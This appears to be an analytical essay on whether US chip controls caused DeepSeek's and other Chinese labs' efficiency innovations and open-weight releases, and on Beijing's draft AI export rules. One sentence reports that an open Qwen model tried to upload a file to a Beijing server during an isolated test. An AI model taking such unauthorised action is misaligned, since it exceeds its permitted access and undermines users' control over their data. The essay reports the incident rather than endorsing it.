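The figure is still credible for what it measures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general formulas to V3 and predicted 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. V3 therefore followed the usual relation between a model's size and its cost. It was cheap mainly because its design needed few operations. DeepSeek did not get unusual speed from its chips. Dividing 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 2.664 million chip-hours of the main training gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or 35% of the H800's peak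 for 16-bit arithmetic. Large runs commonly reach 40%.

V3's efficiency appears to have been in line with the existing trend. According to RAND, better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months for 12 years, which compounds to a 262,000-fold reduction. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and on this trend a model as good as GPT-4 should by then have needed about a sixth of the compute. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, but outside estimates of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP would put V3's compute at almost exactly a sixth of GPT-4's.

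V3 probably did somewhat better than the trend, since it matched GPT-4o, a later and stronger model, in DeepSeek's tests. If the true halving time were a year, the expected saving would be only 3.4-fold, and V3 would look well ahead of the trend. V3 also used a tenth of the computation per token of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was only five months older. But Meta deliberately chose a simple design for Llama, so that comparison overstates DeepSeek's achievement.

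### Mixture of experts

V3's largest saving comes from its mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates a token to earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. In a dense model such as Llama 3.1, every token uses all of these feed-forward parameters. A mixture-of-experts model splits the feed-forward part into many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few for each token. V3 has 256 of these experts in a layer and sends each token to eight, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

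The mixture-of-experts design saves arithmetic but not memory, because different tokens need different experts and the operator has to keep all 671 billion parameters loaded. It also adds traffic between chips, because the experts sit on different chips and each token's data has to reach the ones it needs. Slow links between chips were the H800's weakness, so a team that wanted only to suit its model to the H800 would hardly have chosen this design. The choice makes more sense for a team that had too few chips of any kind, or too little money.

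*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) traces the design to papers from 2017 and 2022 by researchers at Google, which had no shortage of chips. DeepSeek improved it. If the router sends too many tokens to one expert, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Earlier developers discouraged this by adding a penalty during training, which made the model slightly worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustment to each expert's score that affects only which experts the router chooses. After every training step, the system lowers the score of an overloaded expert by a small fixed amount and raises the score of an underused one. This method helps on clusters with any kind of chip.

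Alibaba moved in the same direction, and so did OpenAI when it published open weights in August 2025.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 (2024) | 236 | 21 | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 30.5 | 3.3 | 10.8% |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 | 5.1 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1,600 | 49 | 3.1% |
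| Alibaba, Qwen3.8 (2026) | 2,400 | 95 | 4.0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (2026) | 125 | 6 | 4.8% |

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports that the last of these models beat a predecessor with 397 billion parameters on eight of 14 benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the rest. The newer model has about a third as many active parameters and trained on a third as many tokens, so it needed roughly a ninth of the training compute. The Qwen team also moved another 51 billion parameters, stored in tables that the model looks up by short sequences of tokens, from the AI chip to the server's ordinary memory. This saves high-bandwidth memory, which the United States restricted in December 2024, though its high price gives labs everywhere a reason to use less of it.

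### Compressed memory and 8-bit arithmetic

A model writes one token at a time, using all the earlier tokens at each step. In every layer, it stores two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. Reading it from memory often takes longer than the arithmetic, which leaves the chip's processors idle.

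DeepSeek shrinks the key-value cache with multi-head latent attention. The model stores one short compressed list per token and layer, from which it can reconstruct the keys and values. Zhao and colleagues put V3's cache at 70 kilobytes per token, against 327 for Qwen2.5-72B and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the longest V3 accepts, V3's cache takes 9 gigabytes and Llama's takes 66, on chips that hold 80. An operator can therefore serve several long conversations in the memory that one would otherwise fill.

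The method reduces the memory a model needs and the time it spends reading that memory. The US rules had not reduced the H800's memory capacity or speed, and DeepSeek introduced the method in V2, in the first half of 2024, before the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory. Developers with plenty of chips were working on the same problem. In 2019, a Google researcher proposed that a model's parallel attention units, or heads, should share keys and values. Meta and Alibaba used a version of that idea in the models that Zhao and colleagues compare with V3.

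Storing numbers in 8 bits (FP8) instead of 16 halves the memory they need and in theory doubles the speed of arithmetic. But 8 bits can represent only a narrow range, and one unusually large value can cause all the others in its group to be rounded coarsely. DeepSeek reduced this error by scaling numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the values passing through the model and 128-by-128 blocks for the weights. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding long sums, which caused errors of up to nearly 2% in one test, so it moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 terms. It kept sensitive parts of the model, such as attention and the router, at higher precision.

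The H100 adds numbers in the same way, so this technique does not make up for anything the US rules removed from the H800. Nvidia had offered software for 8-bit training for some time, though Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier large open model that used it. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, supports small-group scaling directly, which suggests customers with unrestricted access wanted it too.

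DeepSeek's tests of 8-bit training also show that developing ways to save compute can itself require a lot of compute. DeepSeek compared 8-bit and 16-bit training on two smaller models, using about a trillion tokens for each. The larger model resembled V2, with 21 billion active parameters. If its 8-bit and 16-bit versions were both trained on the full trillion tokens, together they needed about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the compute used in V3's final run, to test one technique. Lin and Heim's argument implies that a laboratory with fewer chips would have had to skip such a test or wait longer for the result.

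### Working around the H800's links

Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek explicitly connect one group of their methods to the controls. They write that the H800's NVLink, the fast connection among the eight chips in a server, was reduced from the H100's 900 gigabytes per second to 400 "for regulatory compliance". They then list the methods they used to deal with the slower connection.

During training, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits a single calculation across several chips. The technique requires the chips to exchange results constantly, which the slower links made inefficient. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave different layers to different chips and spread the experts over eight servers, but the chips then spent about as much time exchanging tokens as calculating.

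DeepSeek wrote a schedule called DualPipe to hide the delay caused by moving data between chips. It cuts the work into small pieces and pairs them, so that a chip calculates on one batch of tokens while another batch is in transit. Batches enter from both ends of the chain of layers, which reduces the time chips sit idle but requires the system to keep two copies of the parameters. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for this data transfer and tuned them with low-level instructions.

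Node-limited routing changes the model itself to reduce traffic between servers. Data travels between servers over InfiniBand, which gives each chip about 50 gigabytes per second, and between chips within a server over NVLink, which delivers about 160 in practice. A token whose eight experts sat on eight different servers would have to cross the slower network eight times. DeepSeek put 32 experts on each server and limited each token to four servers. The system sends the token once to each of those servers, then passes it over NVLink to the right chips.

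This rule is harder to attribute to export controls than DualPipe is. It reduces traffic on InfiniBand by making more use of NVLink, but the controls had slowed NVLink, not InfiniBand. On H100s, NVLink is nominally about 9 times as fast as InfiniBand, compared with 4 times on the H800, so there would be at least as much reason to keep a token's experts together. DualPipe would also help on H100s, because H100 servers depend on the same slow network. DeepSeek reports that DualPipe has advantages even where communication is not a heavy burden.

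The hardware paper also gives direct evidence that DeepSeek was short of chips in number. Its network design could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but the company deployed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints". The phrase does not specify whose policy, and the explanation is hard to reconcile with the report that DeepSeek had 50,000 H800s, unless those chips were elsewhere or used for other work.

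### Sparse attention and V4

In ordinary attention, every token consults every earlier token, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and agents that work on a task for hours accumulate far more. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a single change to the previous model's architecture that deals with this cost. A small, cheap component, the indexer, gives each earlier token s a score for its relevance to the current token t:

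I(t, s) = Σ_j w_j × ReLU(q_j · k_s).

Here q_j and k_s are short lists of numbers that represent the current token and an earlier one. Their dot product measures how well they match, ReLU turns negative results into zero, and the weights w_j set how much each of the indexer's parts counts. The model then runs full attention only on the highest-scoring tokens. As *IndexCache* (2026) explains, DeepSeek keeps 2,048 of them, so the work of attention itself grows in proportion to the text's length L instead of its square. At the end of a 128,000-token text, the model attends to about one earlier token in 60.

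The indexer takes little computation, but it still has to score every token, and on very long prompts this becomes the largest use of processing time. *AttentionIndex* (2026) reports that scoring and selection take more than half of the time needed to read a million-token prompt on DeepSeek's V4-Flash and on Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which uses the same method.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) therefore shortens the list before searching it. Some layers merge every few tokens (four in V4-Flash) into one compressed entry, and the indexer selects from these entries. Other layers compress much more heavily and attend to all the resulting entries. A separate window keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its KV cache, even though it has more active parameters. The follow-up, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), activates only 8 billion parameters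 per token when processing a prompt and 16 billion when generating output.

DeepSeek presents these savings as a way to support long reasoning and long tasks, not as a response to the controls. They reduce the hardware needed to serve users, which would help a company short of chips. They also reduce the hardware needed for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many long answers during training. Despite the greater efficiency, DeepSeek used more compute to train V4-Pro than V3. By the same rule of six operations, V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens come to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3's total.

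V4 also shows signs of the changing chip supply. DeepSeek removed the limit on how many servers a token can be sent to and wrote a new schedule that processes the experts' work in waves. The schedule ran 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as good conventional software, and DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek also stores V4's expert weights as 4-bit numbers, which on existing chips saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic.

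### Timing, dose and comparison

Most of these methods have roots that predate the shortage. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, built Fire-Flyer, its cluster of 10,000 A100s, to an unusually low-cost design when it could still buy chips freely. Zhao and colleagues present V3 as a continuation of that approach. The habit of economising therefore came before the controls, and a hedge fund's attention to costs may explain it. Sparse attention arrived the year Washington halted H20 sales, but also a year after OpenAI's o1 had shown that models improve when they reason at length, which gave every laboratory a reason to reduce the computing power needed to process long texts.

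Comparing periods and companies by how scarce chips were gives little support to the claim that scarcity was the main cause. DeepSeek did much of its best-known work in 2024, when its chip handicap was mild. The H800 was about as good as an H100 for DeepSeek's purposes, while the H20 that replaced it was 6.7 times slower at arithmetic, according to Lin and Heim. Alibaba, with far more computing power, has built models about as sparse as DeepSeek's. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) reports that Tencent, another rich company, trained its Hunyuan-Large model on lower-grade chips with the help of better software. But the paper also argues that large Chinese companies were still obtaining controlled chips, so it is hard to know how severe the shortage was for any of them.

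Lin and Heim argue that if having less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, which they do not. This argument is weaker than it seems because compute also improves models directly, so a laboratory with few chips could be more inventive than its rivals and still fall behind.

Developers outside China provide the strongest evidence against a purely Chinese explanation. Mistral released a mixture-of-experts model in December 2023, a year before V3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b activates a smaller share of its parameters than V3 does, and it stored most of them in about 4 bits each months before V4 did. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) cites the Stanford AI Index's finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October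 2024, before V3 appeared. The paper also finds that Chinese research shifted toward efficiency after 2022. This would support Brookings, but the finding rests on a count of papers that doesn't separate overall growth from a change of emphasis.

The comparison is limited because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google say little about how their best models work, so outsiders cannot tell whether they developed methods like DeepSeek's. Lin and Heim suggest that American companies may have made similar discoveries and kept them private. If so, DeepSeek differed from them partly in its willingness to publish. Alternatively, the closed laboratories, which had ample chips, may never have tried some of DeepSeek's methods.

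Brookings and RAND disagree less than they appear to. Scarcity can lead a laboratory to put a larger share of its effort into efficiency and still make fewer discoveries, because it can run fewer experiments. Heim and Huang add that better methods have two effects. The access effect lets smaller developers reach a given capability, which matters for misuse, and the performance effect lets developers with large clusters build stronger systems. Heim and Huang were glad that DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,000 H800s rather than 200,000 of Nvidia's newest chips.

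Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, told The Cipher Brief that efficiency and raw compute "aren't substitutes at the frontier" and that developers need both. This is consistent with DeepSeek's own assessment, which put V4-Pro about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning. More chips would probably have made DeepSeek's efficiency methods more valuable to it.

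### A judgement by method

Avoiding tensor parallelism and tuning DualPipe to the H800 are the clearest responses to chip denial. The H800 existed only because of the October 2022 rule, and DeepSeek's engineers give its slower links as the reason for both choices. With H100s they would probably still have overlapped calculation and communication, but in a simpler way. This engineering compensated for the slower links and brought V3's chips up to an ordinary rate of work. It does not explain why V3 needed so few operations.

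Node-limited routing is weaker evidence that scarcity drove efficiency research. DeepSeek lists it among its adaptations to the H800, but it relieves a bottleneck that H100 clusters also have. DeepSeek's work to make V4's schedule run on Ascend chips is more clearly a result of chip denial, together with Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips. That work helps DeepSeek change suppliers as well as save compute.

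Scarcity probably made 8-bit training more urgent and may have brought its adoption forward by some months. Anyone with an H100 could get the gain, and Nvidia was already promoting 8-bit training, so other developers would very likely have adopted it even without the controls.

Mixture of experts did not result from chip denial. Google developed it first, developers with plenty of chips also use it, and it puts a heavy load on the links between chips, which US export controls had slowed. A shortage of chips may have led DeepSeek and Alibaba to rely on it earlier or more heavily, but a shortage of money could have had the same effect, at least on DeepSeek.

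There is little sign that the US chip controls led to multi-head latent attention. The technique came before the restriction on high-bandwidth memory, and it lowers the cost of serving users on any chip.

Scarcity's role is hardest to judge for sparse attention and V4's compression. They appeared when DeepSeek's chip shortage was probably at its worst, and they save compute where a company with many users and few chips needs it most. But demand for long reasoning was growing everywhere in the same months. The controls may well have made this work a higher priority for DeepSeek, though with unlimited chips it would probably still have done the work and used it to train a larger model.

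## Whether scarcity caused the release of open-weight models

Efficient design makes a model cheaper to run for anyone who has a copy, and the leading Chinese laboratories have let anyone download their models. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a brief from Stanford University's HAI institute and its DigiChina project, reports that more than a dozen Chinese organisations were publishing the weights of powerful models by December 2025. In September of that year, models derived from Chinese ones made up 63% of the new modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google meanwhile kept their best models closed. If chip denial caused this difference, US policy contributed to the release of capable models that no one can recall.

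### How a shortage could lead a laboratory to publish

A laboratory with few chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving users of the current one. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) mentions this conflict as one reason open release suits Chinese start-ups. Once the laboratory publishes its weights, cloud companies and other hosts can run the model on their own chips and charge customers for inference. The laboratory loses some sales but keeps more of its chips for research.

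The size of that loss depends on how short of chips the laboratory is. If five times as many customers want the model as its chips can serve, and publication sends half of them to other hosts, the remaining demand is still 2.5 times what the laboratory can supply, so it sells as much as before. If only half as many customers want the model as its chips can serve, it loses revenue with every customer who leaves. Scarcity therefore reduces the revenue lost through publication but does not eliminate the loss, because rival hosts also push down the price that the laboratory can charge.

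In return, the laboratory becomes known abroad, which helps it recruit engineers and raise money. Outsiders also find faults, write software for the model and adapt it to new uses. In one case that Meinhardt and colleagues describe, at least 72 Chinese local government agencies had installed their own versions of DeepSeek's models by March 2025, and state media reported that the people running them sent feedback to DeepSeek's model team.

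Some laboratories have also found a way to earn money from other companies' chips. According to Webster, Moonshot and later Alibaba asked outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, had required only that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue give credit.

DeepSeek fits part of this account. Meinhardt and colleagues note that it and Z.ai have no cloud business and appear to rely on other companies to run their models for clients. In February 2025, weeks after R1 made it famous, DeepSeek stopped accepting new payments for its programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to access its models, because its servers were overloaded. But DeepSeek had published V2 nine months earlier, when few people outside the industry had heard of the company. Demand for its models was probably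 not much larger than its capacity to serve them at that time, so an inability to serve customers can hardly have been the original reason for publishing.

### Other reasons to publish

A latecomer has reasons to release its models' weights even if it has plenty of chips. Customers who already use OpenAI's models will not switch to an unknown company's slightly weaker one at a similar price, but they may try a free one they can modify. ChinaTalk credits openness with winning Chinese companies trust, global adoption and brand recognition at the cost of revenue. The success of freely licensed models then put pressure on other developers to release their weights too.

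Alibaba can also make money from a free model by selling the computing that people need to run it. It is China's largest cloud provider and markets Qwen as software that businesses can build on. When Alibaba published Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April 2026, Alibaba Cloud also sold access to it under the name qwen3.6-flash. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model. Meinhardt and colleagues think this choice may bring Alibaba cloud customers from across South-East Asia.

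Some founders say they believe in openness for its own sake. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that publishing was more a cultural act than a commercial one, that it earned a company respect, and that a closed model gives only a temporary advantage when technology changes fast. He called the chip embargo DeepSeek's main problem in the same interview, but did not give it as his reason for publishing. Founders have an interest in sounding principled, and respect also helps with hiring. Still, Liang had little reason to hide a chip shortage he was already complaining about.

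Foreign customers may refuse to send their data to a Chinese company's servers. Open weights let them run the model on their own machines, so a Chinese laboratory can reach banks, hospitals and government offices that would never use its hosted service. This reason for releasing weights comes from political distrust, which would exist even if Chinese laboratories had all the chips they wanted. Releasing the weights does not remove the distrust entirely. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*).

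The Chinese state has favoured open source since at least its 2017 plan for AI, five years before the chip controls. A recent policy document encourages universities to consider open-source contributions alongside publications when they assess academics. Abroad, Beijing presents open models as a fair alternative to American export controls and closed systems. But the state has mostly helped open-weight developers by creating a friendly environment rather than by subsidising them, and DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. The premier, Li Qiang, invited DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium only after the company's V3 model had attracted attention.

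### What DeepSeek and Alibaba released

Chinese laboratories have repeatedly released models under two standard licences, MIT and Apache 2.0. Both let anyone use, modify, redistribute and sell a model, and Apache 2.0 also lets users use any of the developer's patents that cover it.

| Model | Date | Form of release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 6 May 2024 | Weights, DeepSeek's own licence |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | Weights, DeepSeek's own licence |
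| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | Weights, MIT |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | Weights, MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | Weights |
| First Qwen (Tongyi Qianwen) | 11 April 2023 | Hosted; first weights in August 2023, Alibaba's own licence |
| Qwen2 | 7 June 2024 | Weights, mostly Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5 | 19 September 2024 | Weights, mostly Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | January 2025 | Hosted only |
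| Qwen3 | 29 April 2025 | Weights, Apache 2.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | Hosted only |
| Qwen3.5 | Early 2026 | Weights, up to 397 billion parameters |
| Qwen3.6 | April 2026 | Weights of smaller models; the strongest hosted only |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Summer 2026 | Weights, with a revenue share from outside hosts |
| Qwen4-Max | 16 November 2026 | Hosted only |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | December 2026 | Weights, Apache 2.0 |

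DeepSeek has published every main model in the table, and its licence terms have loosened. Meinhardt and colleagues say that R1's licence dropped V3's limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use. In early December 2026, the company announced safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights.

Alibaba's record is less consistent. It has published the weights of small and medium-sized models throughout, including Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as designed for local use. It has repeatedly changed course on its strongest models. It kept Qwen2.5-Max, Qwen3-Max and the best version of Qwen3.6 available only through its own service, but published the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max. Stan presents the closed Qwen4-Max as a break with earlier Qwen flagships, but Alibaba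 had kept several of those closed too.

### Timing

Chinese developers were publishing model weights before chip denial began. Researchers at Tsinghua University, working with the start-up now called Z.ai, released GLM-130B in August 2022, two months before the first controls. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights a year later, when it could still buy Nvidia's H800 chips. By then Meta had released LLaMA, which gave Chinese laboratories a successful example to copy, and many built their first models on its weights and design.

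Licences for Chinese models became more permissive between 2024 and 2025, while chip supplies tightened. But DeepSeek chose the MIT licence for R1 in January 2025, three months before the US halted H20 sales. Alibaba published Qwen3 about two weeks after the halt, too soon for the halt to have reshaped a programme that takes many months. Meinhardt and colleagues point to competitive pressure from the success of freely licensed models. The GitHub forks that Jin and colleagues counted measure demand, so they don't show whether scarcity caused the releases.

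Alibaba's changes in release policy are more useful evidence because they concern one company under one set of controls, and their known sequence counts against the scarcity explanation. If a shortage of chips drove publication, Alibaba should have published its best models when chips were scarcest and closed them as supplies improved. In January 2026 the Qwen team's technical lead said that meeting demand took most of its computing resources, and by May no Chinese company had received an H200. Between those dates Alibaba kept the best version of Qwen3.6 closed and served it only from its own data centres. It published Qwen3.8-Max in the summer, at about the time the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent. However, domestic chips could have changed Alibaba's supply in ways outsiders can't see.

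Qwen4-Max may show a less direct effect of scarcity. Alibaba says the average cost of a task on its internal test fell from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67. If cost is proportional to chip use, the same data centres could complete about 2.7 times as many tasks. A more efficient model increases K, the number of customers a laboratory can serve, and so weakens its reason to give the model away. Both figures come from Alibaba and may partly reflect its pricing decisions.

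### Companies with more and fewer chips

The best support for the claim that scarcity caused open-weight releases is that the labs with fewer chips have been more open. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have few chips, have repeatedly published the weights of their leading models. Alibaba, which has many more, sometimes does, while ByteDance, which also has many, has kept its main models closed.

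The same order would appear, though, if the cause were money or customers. The start-ups have no large cloud business to protect and no product as popular as TikTok. Chip denial applies to all five companies, so most of the difference between them comes from their wealth and existing businesses. A laboratory with little money would struggle to serve millions of users even if Nvidia could sell to it freely.

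Alibaba's case supports the explanation that open models help sell cloud services. It gives away models that developers can run cheaply, and it earns money when they need more computing or a stronger model. Webster thinks business reasons are also the most likely explanation for the closed version of Qwen3.6, since Alibaba has the infrastructure to serve customers and other services to sell them. Cloud sales can therefore explain both open and closed releases, so the explanation is plausible but hard to disprove. It is harder to explain by cloud sales alone why Alibaba asked outside hosts of Qwen3.8-Max for a share of revenue. The request suggests that Alibaba either could not serve all the demand itself or did not expect foreign customers to come to its cloud.

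ByteDance has published some models, but it runs Doubao on models it has not released. This supports explanations based on a company's own products, because ByteDance has an established app and plenty of data centres, and so gains little from letting others host its best model. It is also evidence that state encouragement alone is not enough to cause release, since ByteDance heard the same official praise for open source as everyone else. The case is consistent with the claim that scarcity drives release, but only if scarcity is distinguished from the embargo, which ByteDance also faces.

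The chief executive of Baidu, China's leading search company, was among the country's most prominent defenders of closed models, yet Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. It had announced the change in February, a few weeks after DeepSeek released R1 and two months before the H20 halt. Competition from DeepSeek explains that timing far better than any change in Baidu's chip supply does. If a chip shortage had contributed to DeepSeek's openness, it would therefore have contributed indirectly to Baidu's too, even if Baidu had enough chips.

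Meta provides the clearest evidence outside China that a company can release open-weight models without being short of chips. It released successive Llama models while building some of the world's largest AI clusters. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that Meta did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform. A year later he wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released, and Meta then moved away from open releases. It had plenty of chips before and after the change, which suggests that its decisions had more to do with commercial strategy, and to some extent concern about risk, than with scarcity.

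Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, although chip denial does not apply to it. Meinhardt and colleagues list one of its models among the few non-Chinese entries at the top of a December 2025 ranking of open models. Mistral also started after OpenAI, and European customers who worry about sending data to American clouds can run its models themselves. Its case supports the latecomer explanation, and perhaps the explanation that customers distrust foreign hosting. But Mistral has far less money than the American leaders, so it may find serving users difficult for much the same practical reasons as DeepSeek. Scarcity could therefore encourage open release even at a company not subject to chip denial.

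Judging by these cases, chip denial was a contributing cause of open release at the start-ups and a minor one at Alibaba. At DeepSeek, scarcity seems more likely to have kept the company releasing weights after it became famous than to have started the practice. With unlimited chips, DeepSeek would probably still have published V2, V3 and R1, because it was new, unknown and led by a man who said he valued openness. It is less clear that it would have published V4, because by 2026 it had users around the world and, with enough chips, could have earned a great deal by serving them itself.

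### Beijing's draft limits on exporting models

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports (MOFCOM, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理*, 2026). Companies need a licence to export restricted technologies and may not export prohibited ones.

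The draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten. Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and training and inference methods. According to ChinaTalk, the ranking could be based on overall performance, a specialised skill, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name an organisation to decide it.

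The FLOP condition would not yet cover any released Chinese model, but the parameter condition already covers Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. DeepSeek's V4-Pro falls below both limits but could still qualify by ranking in the top ten for usage or efficiency. In September Alibaba announced plans for larger models, with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

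That article ties the size and ranking conditions to models trained on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information that could endanger national security or social stability if it leaked. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), treats training data as a separate test. It reads the draft as a rule that would restrict the export of models trained on important data, with some exceptions, and prohibit the export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category. On that reading, a very large model could need a licence whatever its training data.

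For open-weight models, the draft's exemptions matter more than its thresholds. The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Xie and Huang (2026), reporting on the ministry's briefing in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, write that future open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, which in practice would let a company export as soon as it filed the paperwork. Foreign customers could also use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website without the developer needing an export licence. The controls would cover a copy of the model deployed abroad, but a Chinese company could get an automatic licence to deploy it on its own overseas cloud.

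Under these rules, a laboratory might need an ordinary licence to give a restricted model's weights to one foreign bank, but would qualify for an automatic licence to give them to the whole world. A government mainly worried about misuse would make public release the harder of the two. The arrangement makes more sense if Beijing wants to control the sale of valuable technology while keeping the international influence that open models bring. ChinaTalk classes the model controls as mainly a protection of intellectual property, and notes that in recent years the catalogue has listed technologies that give China leverage over other countries. But the ministry also cites misuse, and the draft would ban the export of some AI tools for generating malicious code.

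### The draft after the consultation

The consultation closed on 15 November, and Beijing appears not to have finalised the draft by early December. Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026), published two days after the deadline, called it a proposal. *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), a note that the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, still treats it as a proposal, but the note describes the consultation in the present tense, so the firm may have written it earlier. The promise of automatic licences is not yet law either.

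One part of the new export control measures took effect at once, and since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies, including those already under way. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) warns that the range of activities companies must register is still unsettled. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The registration form also has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

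Registration did not stop publication. Within a week, a state-media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, had registered and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing (ITHome, *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*). The government had reason to publicize an easy success, so the announcement is weak evidence of how it would treat a more sensitive model.

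Alibaba launched the closed Qwen4-Max one day after the consultation ended. The draft may have influenced its decision to keep the model closed. The model's 2.4 trillion parameters exceed one of the thresholds, and the ministries had consulted major companies before publishing their proposal, according to ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). But the draft did not force Alibaba to keep the weights. Alibaba could have registered, as DeepSeek did, and publishing the weights before the final rule might have secured the exemption for public technology. ChinaTalk expected that exemption to make laboratories hurry to publish. That Alibaba did not publish suggests a commercial motive, caution about where Beijing's policy was heading, or worry about misuse. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, group the closed release with moves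 by Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot to reduce their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

### What a limit on openness implies about scarcity

The draft is a state proposal, so it is indirect evidence about why companies publish. If anything, it suggests that companies still want to release weights, since Beijing would otherwise have less reason to regulate their export. The draft also shows that official support for openness has conditions. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had called for both open source and stronger control in the same speech in July 2026, and Webster took this to mean that Beijing had not decided how to balance them. He also points out that the government could already stop a company from publishing. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is using the draft to make clear that it can close off the supply of open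 models, but is not doing so.

A chip shortage can make a laboratory want to release its models openly, but the Chinese state decides whether it may. If Beijing had required real approval for each release in 2024, DeepSeek's models might have stayed closed despite the same shortage. A prediction that tighter chip controls will lead to more open models therefore depends on Chinese policy staying permissive.

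Chip denial may even have pushed Beijing toward controlling AI exports, by leading it to see its own best models as something to hold back in turn. The proposed 10^26 FLOP threshold matches the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in the AI Diffusion Rule, and the ministry said it had drawn on international practice. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links the draft to China's competition with the US. But the ministry denies that the measure targets any country, and China has revised the catalogue many times since 2001, so this influence remains a conjecture. If it is real, chip denial made the Chinese government less favourable to openness while encouraging it at laboratories that could not serve their users.

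The US rule on rented compute came a month after the draft, so the draft cannot have been a reaction to the rule's final text. The closed release of Qwen4-Max in November does not show what laboratories do when they lose rented chips, because the rule had not yet taken away much capacity. Its grace period for existing data centres runs until February 2027. A better test will come after that. The case that scarcity caused open releases will be much stronger if start-ups that lose rented capacity keep filing for automatic licences and publishing their best models, while equally young companies with enough chips keep theirs closed.

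## Whether scarcity weakened safety testing and safeguards

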